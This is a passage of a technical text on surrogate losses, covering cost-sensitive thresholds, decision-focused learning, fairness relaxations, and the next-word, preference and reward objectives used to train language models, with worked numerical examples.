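Under this rule, training can estimate the probabilities and the user can supply the costs afterwards. If a gentler drug halved the harm from a false alarm, the clinic could lower its threshold to 4.8% without retraining the model. Another clinic with different costs could use the same model. This requires a surrogate that yields probabilities, so cross-entropy is suitable but hinge loss is not.

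Elkan compared this approach with the most common alternative, changing the mix of training examples. To get a threshold of t from a learning method whose threshold is one half, the user multiplies the number of healthy examples by t/(1 − t). For the clinic that factor is 1/10. Of 1,000 patients with a 20% chance of illness, 200 are ill and 800 healthy. Keeping all of the ill and a tenth of the healthy leaves 200 and 80, so 71% of the remaining patients are ill and the method labels the whole group ill. The same step raises the share of ill patients in the 2% group to only 17%, so the clinic still sends that group home.

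The arithmetic is right, but the clinic would have to discard 90% of its healthy records, unless its software can give them a lower weight instead. Elkan also argues that changing the mix of classes has little effect on some standard methods. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so a new mix changes only their estimate of how common each class is. For decision trees, he proves that one criterion for choosing the branches is unaffected by the mix, and he expects the effect on other criteria to be small. Pruning, which removes branches, is very sensitive to the mix. When illness is rare, the popular C4.5 method often prunes the tree to a single node that classifies everyone as healthy.

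Estimating first requires probabilities accurate enough to fall on the right side of the threshold. If the model's estimate for the 20% group were 40%, the clinic would make the same decisions as before. If it were 5%, the clinic would send the group home and its costs would go back up to 550. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the measurements as independent within each class. Its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but it tends to put patients in the right order.

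He recommends finding the threshold by experiment in such cases. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 5% and 99.9% to the clinic's three groups. The clinic can add up the costs at each possible threshold, using patients kept out of training, and will find that any threshold between 1% and 5% gives the lowest total. This works without accurate probabilities, but the clinic has to repeat it whenever its costs change, and it needs enough ill patients in the sample to detect the difference.

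Someone also has to specify the costs, and it is easy to get them wrong, even in published figures. In a well-known set of German credit records, rejecting a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan objects that the bank neither gains nor loses money on a rejected applicant, whether or not they would have repaid. Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. If it approves one good and one bad applicant and rejects one of each, it loses 4. If it instead approves four good applicants, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the published costs total 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

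The inconsistency is less harmful than Elkan's discussion might suggest, because it doesn't change any decision. With either set of figures, the bank should reject applicants whose chance of default exceeds one in six. The published costs measure each decision against the best one for that applicant, which is enough to choose between decisions but not to keep the bank's accounts.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. These figures give a different threshold for every amount:

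| Transaction | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |

The bank knows the amount before it decides, but a clinic often doesn't know how much a missed illness would harm a particular patient, who may live alone or far from a hospital. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities Are Both Unknown*, conclude that in many applications a system has to learn to estimate both the costs and the probabilities.

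### Surrogates with the costs built in

An engineer can also put the costs into the training loss. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) does this for cross-entropy by using real-world costs, such as money lost, as weights. If the clinic multiplies the loss of every ill patient by 10, the best output for the 20% group is 71%, the same as with Elkan's rebalancing. A cut-off of one half then has the same effect as a threshold of 1/11 on the true probability. However, the output is no longer the chance of illness, and a doctor who read it that way would overestimate the risk. Dividing the output's odds by 10 recovers the true probability.

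*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) extends the theory of Bartlett and colleagues to errors whose costs depend on the true label. Its bounds relate a model's surrogate risk to its expected cost instead of its error rate, and useful bounds exist exactly when the surrogate is calibrated for those costs.

The hinge loss can be weighted by the clinic's costs, as 10 × max(0, 1 − f) for ill patients and max(0, 1 + f) for healthy ones. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, the expected loss is then 4.0 at a score of −1, 2.8 at 0 and 1.6 at 1. The best score is now positive, so the patient is treated, which has the lower expected cost. A score at or just below zero has an excess surrogate risk of 1.2, equal to the difference between the expected costs of sending the patient home (2.0) and treating them (0.8).

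Scott also studies losses that treat the two classes' margins differently, which he calls uneven margin losses. For instance, the loss could be max(0, 1 − f) for ill patients and max(0, 1 + f/10) for healthy ones. The expected loss is then flat at a score of zero when p = (1 − p)/10, which again gives a threshold of 1/11, even though neither formula is multiplied by 10. Combining uneven margins with class weights can shift the threshold unintentionally. If an engineer weighted the ill patients by 10 and also used max(0, 1 + f/2) for the healthy ones, perhaps because illness is rare in the data, the threshold would move to 1/21.

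Whether to build the costs into training depends mostly on the model class. Buja and colleagues argued in favour of doing so because a linear model that cannot get every probability right may still draw a good boundary for one cost ratio. However, a model trained that way serves only users with that ratio.

### Google Photos and the cost of a label

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has used a failure of Google's Photos app as evidence that engineers treat all errors as equally costly when they aren't. In the summer of 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the new app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". According to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), the folder with that name held more than 80 photos of the friend, taken at a concert.

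In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes that nobody outside Google knows exactly how the labelling error happened. But he considers it almost certain that the algorithm minimised a fixed loss function that treated every error as equally bad. He argues that the public outcry showed this was not Google's true loss. He adds that thousands of labels give millions of possible confusions, too many for Google to have weighted each one in advance. He would prefer an algorithm that is uncertain how bad each error is, asks its designers which mistakes are worse, and sometimes declines to label a picture. This applies his broader view, described in Quanta Magazine, that nobody can list and weight every goal correctly beforehand.

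The label, the apology and the remedy are well documented, but Russell's account of the loss function is an inference from common practice, though a reasonable one. *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way* (Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) calls cross-entropy the most common loss for tasks with many classes, and proposes a replacement because cross-entropy does not distinguish between the wrong labels. If a photo shows a person and the model gives "person" a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92 whether the other 60% went to "statue" or to "gorilla".

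The assumption of equal costs comes in after training, if the app shows whichever label is most probable. Cross-entropy itself does not depend on that assumption, because it rewards true probabilities, which are useful at any costs. Suppose a model gives a photo a 60% chance of showing a gorilla and a 40% chance of showing a person. Calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000, calling a gorilla a person costs 1, and showing no label costs 0.5. The label "gorilla" then has an expected cost of 400, "person" 0.6 and no label 0.5, so the app should show no label. A system trained on ordinary cross-entropy could choose the option with the lowest expected cost without any change to its loss function.

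Two former Google employees who worked on the system gave The New York Times a different explanation (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). They said that the training images had included too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. But Alciné recalls that some public figures defended Google by saying it had taken care to include "diverse people" in its photos.

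If the employees are right, better costs might not have prevented the error. With the costs above, the app should show "gorilla" only when the label's probability exceeds 99.95%. An overconfident network trained on few dark-skinned faces could assign the label a probability of 99.99% for a photo of a person, and the app would still show it. Both explanations can be true, since poor data can produce the wrong probability and a rule that ignores costs can then act on it. But the public evidence for poor data is much more direct than the evidence for ignored costs.

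The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who replied to Alciné, describing the mistake as "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". He wrote this after the event, so it proves little about the design, but his comment makes it less likely that anyone at Google believed all errors were equally serious. If the app did treat them as equal, that was more likely the software's default than anyone's judgment about the errors.

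ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Zunger also said Google had had problems with people of all races being labelled as dogs. This strengthens Russell's point about the number of costs. Even a table with millions of entries, one for each pair of labels, would have a single cost for calling a person a gorilla, but the harm depends on who the person is, because the word repeats an old racist insult against Black people.

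Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports that Google's remedy was to stop using the label. When The New York Times tested the app with 44 images in 2023, it recognised most animals but no primates except lemurs. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This is a cost-sensitive decision that sets the cost of a mistake so high that the app never applies the label, whatever probability the model assigns to it. Google made the decision by hand, for a few labels, after the harm had shown which entries in the cost table mattered.

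### Training on the cost of the decision

Many predictions are used to choose among more than two options. A delivery firm predicts travel times and then picks a route, and an investor predicts returns and then picks a portfolio. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictor on the quality of the final choice. The general approach is often called decision-focused learning, and their version is known as SPO.

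Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w a decision, such as which roads to take. The total cost of a decision is c·w, the sum of the costs of everything it includes. Write w*(ĉ) for the decision that looks cheapest under the prediction, and z*(c) for the lowest total cost anyone could have achieved. The SPO loss is

c·w*(ĉ) − z*(c),

the extra cost of having relied on the prediction. It is zero for any forecast that leads to the best decision, however inaccurate the forecast is.

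Suppose a nurse from the clinic drives to patients and can take either the ring road or the road through town. A linear model uses the traffic level to predict how many minutes the ring road saves. The table shows the actual minutes saved and the predictions of two such models.

| Traffic level | Minutes really saved | Line with the lowest squared error | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4.4 | −13 |
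| 2 | −2 | −0.8 | −7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 5 |

If the nurse follows the line with the lowest squared error, she takes the ring road at traffic level 3 and loses 2 minutes. The other line has four times the squared error (172 against 43.2), but following it always puts her on the faster road, so its SPO loss is zero.

Training on this loss directly runs into the same obstacle as training on the error count. A small change in the line leaves the nurse's choice unchanged almost everywhere, so the loss has no useful slope, and it jumps by 2 minutes when the prediction for level 3 crosses zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a convex surrogate, the SPO+ loss:

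max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − z*(c).

With two options, the SPO+ loss simplifies to max(0, d − 2d̂), where d is the number of minutes the better road saves and d̂ is the saving the model predicts. The loss is zero when the predicted saving is at least half the real one. When d is always 1, this is hinge loss with a margin of 2d̂, and the SPO loss is the zero-one loss. In the table, the SPO+ loss totals 8 for the line with the lowest squared error and 0 for the other line. So a method designed to train models on something closer to what the user cares about still needs a stand-in to make the optimisation work, for much the same reason as classification does.

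Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the approach on shortest-path and portfolio problems. They report that it can bring significant improvements, particularly when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relationship. The nurse's straight line is misspecified because no line passes through all four true values. Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved that SPO+ is consistent for the SPO loss under conditions they call mild. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) added bounds that convert excess SPO+ risk into excess SPO risk, much as ψ does for classification. Its experiments compare SPO+ with absolute and squared prediction error on portfolios and on classification with unequal costs.

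The conditions matter for the clinic. One of them is that, for patients with the same record, the costs are spread symmetrically around their average. At the clinic, treatment is better by 10 for an ill patient and worse by 1 for a healthy one, which is far from symmetric. If the model predicts that treatment is better by g, the expected SPO+ loss for the 20% group is

0.2 × max(0, 10 − 2g) + 0.8 × max(0, 1 + 2g).

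This is lowest at g = −0.5, so the model would send the group home, as the Bayes classifier does. But the true average benefit of treatment is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. With enough data, an ordinary regression on squared error would find this value, and so would lead to a better decision here than the loss built around the decision does.

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) shows how settled the substitution has become. It starts from the SPO loss, which is generally non-convex, and adopts SPO+ to keep the computation tractable. The same holds for a variant of the loss that breaks ties. Ties matter because a model that predicts equal costs for every option makes all decisions look equally good, and a loss that resolves ties in the model's favour would score that uninformative prediction well.

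*Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024), a review, claims more than these results justify when it says the literature has shown SPO to perform better than predicting first and optimising afterwards. If the model class contains the true average costs, minimising squared error finds them in the limit and makes every decision with a linear objective correct, so SPO cannot improve on it there. The review notes that Elmachtoub and Grigas's version assumes a linear objective and a set of allowed decisions that does not depend on the predicted quantity, so that version would not cover a clinic that has to predict how many beds will be free.

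Predictions trained for one decision may also be poor for another. Suppose the ring road now has a toll that the nurse considers worth 6 minutes. She should then take the road only at traffic level 4, where it saves 10 minutes. The line with the lowest squared error predicts 6.4 there and gets all four decisions right. The line with no SPO+ loss predicts 5, so she stays in town and loses a net 4 minutes. Training on the decision is attractive when the decision is fixed and the model is crude, but the case for estimating first is stronger when several users share the predictions or costs change often.

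### A fairness rule and its relaxation

Some aims are limits on a model's behaviour rather than costs to add up. Suppose the clinic offers a check-up to every patient whose score is above zero, and a regulator requires it to offer check-ups to the same share of patients from each of two districts. This requirement, called demographic parity, is itself a stand-in for fairness, and a debatable one if illness is more common in one district.

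Each group's share of positive decisions depends on how many of its scores are above zero, so it changes in jumps, just as the error count does. Engineers therefore replace the fairness requirement with a smoother one. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes a relaxation of the demographic parity metric that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. Relaxations of this metric typically compare the groups' average outputs instead of their shares.

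Suppose the model turns scores into probabilities, so that a score above zero becomes a probability above 50%. In the north district it gives 60 of every 100 patients a probability of 60% and the other 40 a probability of 10%. In the south it gives everyone 40%. The average is 40% in both districts, so the relaxed requirement holds exactly. But the clinic offers check-ups to 60% of the northern patients and to nobody in the south.

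*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that a model can satisfy many of the relaxed fairness constraints in use and still be very unfair by the original definition. This failure resembles the surrogate gap in classification, where counting mistakes reveals a poor surrogate for the error rate. It is harder to notice, though, because an engineer who sees that the relaxed constraint holds may not think to count the decisions in each group.

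A closer approximation helps. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) trained models with a limit on disparate impact, the gap between groups in favourable decisions, and measured the gap that resulted. The gap was far from the limit when the surrogate was an S-shaped sigmoid curve, but almost reached it with a smoothed step, which follows the jump more closely. When the limit was strict, rescaling the surrogates also brought the gap much closer to it.

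The clinic's two districts show why the curve's shape matters. Multiplying every score by 10 before applying the S-shaped curve changes an output of 60% to 98.3%, 40% to 1.7% and 10% to practically zero. The average outputs are then 59% in the north and 1.7% in the south. The relaxed measure now shows a gap of 57 percentage points, close to the real gap of 60, and training would have to reduce it. But a curve that steep is nearly flat away from zero and is not convex, so the model is harder to optimise, which partly defeats the purpose of relaxing the rule. Whichever curve the clinic uses, it can tell whether the model meets the regulator's requirement by counting the check-ups offered in each district.

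## Language models: predicting text, fitting preferences and earning rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. Many also reward it for answers that pass an automatic check. Each stage has a different objective and a different justification for any gap between that objective and what users want.

### Predicting the next word

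A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the cross-entropy for the token that actually came next.

Suppose a training document contains the words "The patient has a fever". After "has", the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, and after "a" it gives "fever" a probability of 0.1. The two losses are 0.693 and 2.303. Their sum, 2.996, is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, the model's probability for the two words together. Adding the losses over a whole document therefore gives the cross-entropy for that document.

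Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when the probability predicted for each next token matches how often that token follows the same preceding text. If 30% of web pages that discuss treating a cold recommend antibiotics, the output of the best possible predictor will recommend them 30% of the time, and training on more text of the same kind wouldn't change that.

For someone who wants a model of text, cross-entropy is the target loss. It becomes a stand-in when people use the model as an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into an assistant. They called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is different from following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

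Their results support the distinction. They first trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further passes, so they trained for 16 passes. After the later stages of training, their contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

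Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a group that included three OpenAI researchers, have since repeated the point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare a model to autocomplete when it has only been trained to predict text, and say later training should turn it into one that doesn't state falsehoods confidently, except in cases such as a user asking for fiction.

### Why rare facts produce errors

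A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that training on cross-entropy would lead to such errors even if the training text contained none.

Suppose 80% of the birthday questions in the training text are answered with the right date and the other 20% with "I don't know". The model is then asked about someone whose birthday never appeared in the text. Nothing in the text helps it choose a date, so its expected loss is lowest if it spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 365 dates and gives the other 20% to "I don't know". When it generates an answer, it states a wrong date almost 80% of the time. A more cautious model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 99%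 would rarely state a wrong date, but its expected loss would be 8.41 instead of 5.22.

The general argument compares writing with classification. Divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors. The model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E. To test this classifier, draw half of the cases from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half at random from the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

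rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between two frequencies: how often text from the training distribution is among the accepted statements, and how often the model's own text is. The proof is short:

1. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of valid text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.
2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E. The share of errors accepted is therefore at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
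3. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model generates a rejected statement. Such a statement is either an error or one of at most V valid statements, each with a probability of no more than 1/E.
4. Adding the two shares gives the bound.

Minimizing cross-entropy should leave a flexible enough model with a small δ. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all accepted statements by a common factor and rescale the total to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size δ when the factor is 1, so if δ isn't zero, changing the factor can lower the loss. But a model that never made errors would need a large δ wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart.

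For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many facts occur only once in the training data. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear nowhere else, about 20% of new questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. The theorem subtracts allowances for chance, which shrink as the number of examples grows. With δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate here is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million.

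Models also make errors on text that follows a pattern if the model class is too small to capture it. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. If one sentence begins "she lost it", another begins "he lost it", and both continue "completely out of", the pronoun is too far back to affect whether the model predicts "her mind" or "his mind". Its error rate over the two sentences is therefore at least one half, whatever loss its designers use.

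### Grading that rewards guessing

These results apply only to models trained just to predict text. An assistant could avoid hallucinating by looking up the answers to a fixed list of questions and answering "I don't know" to all others. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute the hallucinations that survive later training to the tests developers use to compare models.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

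They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some stated t. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The same calculation gave the clinic its treatment threshold of 1/11, with a false alarm where this one has a wrong answer.

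| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the cost for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some national exams subtract points for wrong answers, as earlier hallucination tests have done. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use a confidence threshold for answering and to state it in their instructions. If the threshold isn't stated, the model that scores best under one threshold will answer too often or too rarely to score best under another. Stating it allows a single model to adjust how often it answers and score best under all of them.

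*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala for having no notion of truth apart from the training text. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but it then has to assume that the training text contains no errors.

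The scoring rule is also crude. It deducts the same number of points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong drug dose, and the same number for a biography with one false sentence as for one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm, but say this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Their rule therefore penalizes errors without measuring the harm they do to the user.

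The explanation of why hallucinations persist is also less secure than the theorem. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that guessing maximises the score on a right-or-wrong test and shows that most leading tests work this way. To establish that the tests cause hallucinations to persist, someone would have to change the grading and train models for the new tests.

### Learning from comparisons

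Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

They used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

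e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. If m is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, this is log(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for training reward models on pairs.

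The difference m acts as the margin. It is negative when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, so the logistic loss can stand in for the number of wrongly ranked pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, describe the logistic loss as a convex approximation to the zero-one loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) agrees that reward models only need to get the order right, and adds that the Bradley-Terry loss also aims for calibrated probabilities, which may be a harder problem.

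Only the order of the rewards matters if the clinic generates ten answers and shows the one with the highest reward, but their size also matters if the rewards are then used to train another model.

Even a perfect reward model would predict the contractors' choices, not the users'. Ouyang and colleagues note that the contractors hadn't written the prompts and might misjudge what a user intended. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, and the reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group 69.6% of the time. The contractors also put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reason for this difference was practical and unrelated to gradients, as putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required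 difficult design decisions that the team left for later.

### Preferences without a reward model

Once they have a reward model, developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let π₀(y) be the probability under the starting model, called the reference. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × (Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀ to π),

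where the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's own answers, and β sets how strongly training holds the model back.

This problem has an explicit solution. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*, so it is greatest when π equals π*.

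The size of the rewards affects this solution. When β is 1 and two answers are equally likely under the reference, a reward difference of 1 makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. Doubling all rewards would keep their order the same but make the higher-reward answer 7.4 times as likely as the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the solution in reverse. In the difference between two rewards, β log Z cancels, leaving

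m = β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)),

where w is the answer that people preferred and l is the one they rejected. DPO puts this m into the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It needs neither a reward model nor new answers from the model during training, which makes it cheaper.

Tang and colleagues observed that the derivation works for other losses too. Any convex loss with a negative slope at m = 0 can replace the logistic loss, and this is the same test that Bartlett and colleagues found for classification. Several methods that researchers had proposed separately turn out to be old classification losses with this new margin:

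| Loss | Method for classification | Method for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | logistic regression | DPO |
| Hinge | support vector machine | SLiC |
| Squared error | Adaline | IPO |
| Exponential | AdaBoost | none before 2024 |

The losses differ most when all raters agree. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as m grows, so training keeps moving the model away from the reference, though more and more slowly. Hinge loss and squared error do not fall any further once m reaches 1. Close to the reference, the losses differ mostly in how strongly the model is pulled back towards it. This pull is proportional to β times the ratio of the loss's curvature to the size of its slope, both measured at zero. The ratio is 1 for squared error and the exponential loss but ½ for the logistic loss, which DPO uses, so DPO needs a larger β for the same pull.

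Tang and colleagues compared the losses by training models to summarise text, with a separate 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. With every loss, summary quality first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference. The best results were similar for all losses, though squared error reached its best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second comparison with a different judge, the losses were again about equally good, and the choice of β appeared to matter more. Hui and Belkin found a similar result when they compared cross-entropy and squared error for ordinary classifiers.

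### How well the trained models rank

Models trained on pairs of answers often fail to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, on common sets of comparisons. Most of the models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, while guessing would get about half of ordinary pairs right.

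The loss itself explains part of this. DPO's margin depends on how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference, while ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities themselves. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also stresses that DPO's decisions compare these ratios. Suppose the reference gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 60%, and that 70% of raters prefer A. Chen and colleagues show that after perfect training the ratio of the two probabilities is

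(0.2/0.6) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.78. If the probabilities of all other answers stay the same, A rises to 35% and B falls to 45%. DPO's margin is positive, so the model ranks the pair correctly by DPO's criterion, but it still produces B more often than A. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.81 and A becomes the more likely answer.

Two long answers can differ greatly in probability, because each probability is a product of hundreds of factors. If the rejected answer starts out e^50 times as likely as the preferred one and β is 0.1, the ranking changes only when m exceeds 5, which requires the loss on that pair to fall from 0.693 to 0.007. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild errors in the reference model can make it almost impossible for DPO to correct a ranking, and in their experiments DPO rarely corrected one.

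But the pull of the reference model doesn't explain the whole shortfall. On one data set, Chen and colleagues calculated how accurately four models would rank pairs of answers if training had been perfect. Using probabilities adjusted for answer length, the models ranked 53% or 54% of pairs correctly, whereas perfect training would have given between 73% and 98% for typical values of β. Without the adjustment, the shortfall was larger. These models are now old, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A user receives an answer that the model generates, and the model may be unlikely to give either answer in the recorded pair.

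Later work has looked for causes in the model class, as researchers had done for linear classifiers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and a single weight θ, where the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore lowers the second's. With one mix of comparisons, DPO sets θ to 0.40, which gives the second answer a probability of 21%, and the average reward falls below its level before training. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO sets θ to −0.43, the second answer's probability is 48%, and the average reward rises. The answers and their true rewards are the same in both cases, so whether training helps depends on how often raters compare each pair.

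Mohri (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, proves that the standard surrogates have no useful consistency guarantee for classes of functions that can't change abruptly between similar inputs, a property typical of neural networks. For example, suppose two answers differ by one comma, 70% of people prefer the first, and the model's rewards for them can differ by at most 0.001. Ranking them wrongly instead of rightly raises the expected logistic loss by only 0.0004, but it raises the probability of disagreeing with a rater from 30% to 70%. A population of such pairs could leave the excess surrogate risk close to zero and the ranking very poor. (Mohri writes of reducing the surrogate loss itself to zero. For the logistic loss this has to mean the excess, because a total loss of zero would rule out any wrongly ranked pair.)

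As a remedy, Mohri requires a minimum margin that depends on how much two answers differ in meaning, so that near-synonyms don't destabilise training. He also finds that, for models of limited capacity, losses that fall off more slowly than the logistic loss have better guarantees. But people may not care much about the order of two nearly identical answers, so counting wrongly ranked pairs may overstate the harm.

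Some evidence also favours the reward models that DPO does without. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) examines why versions of DPO that repeatedly collect new answers beat the original. Its controlled experiments indicate that a key reason is the separate preference model these versions add. The paper proposes training such a model first, then training the language model on its probabilities instead of on single yes-or-no choices.

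### Training on the reward itself

A computer can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems. Developers then give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and train it to maximize its average reward. The average reward is one minus the error rate, so this training optimizes the target itself rather than a surrogate.

This is possible because a language model draws its answers at random. Let R(y) be the reward for answer y. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all answers. A change in the weights changes the probabilities π(y), which vary smoothly, and leaves the rewards alone. The derivative of the expected reward is therefore the sum of R(y) times the derivative of π(y), which equals

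the average, over the model's own answers, of R(y) × (derivative of log π(y)).

This is called the policy gradient. A program can estimate it without the derivative of the check, by generating answers, checking them and raising the log probability of those that pass. The clinic's model with a temperature cut-off had no useful gradient because it gave each patient a definite label. If it had chosen "ill" with a probability that rose smoothly with temperature, its expected number of mistakes would have had a useful gradient.

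Expected reward can be hard to maximize even though it has a slope. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability q. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that answer's score is q(1 − q), while the slope of log q, which cross-entropy training would use, is 1 − q. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, these slopes are about 0.001 and 0.999. Worse, the model has to produce a right answer by chance before reward training can reinforce it, and at that rate 100 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. Reward training therefore works best on a model that already succeeds fairly often, and training on text prediction first helps produce one.

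Rewarding right answers also changes what the model's probabilities mean. If the model outputs "ill" with probability q, its expected reward is one minus the expected absolute error of q, and that error is smallest when the model always gives the more likely answer. For a patient from the 20% group, the expected reward is therefore highest at q = 0, whereas expected cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.2.

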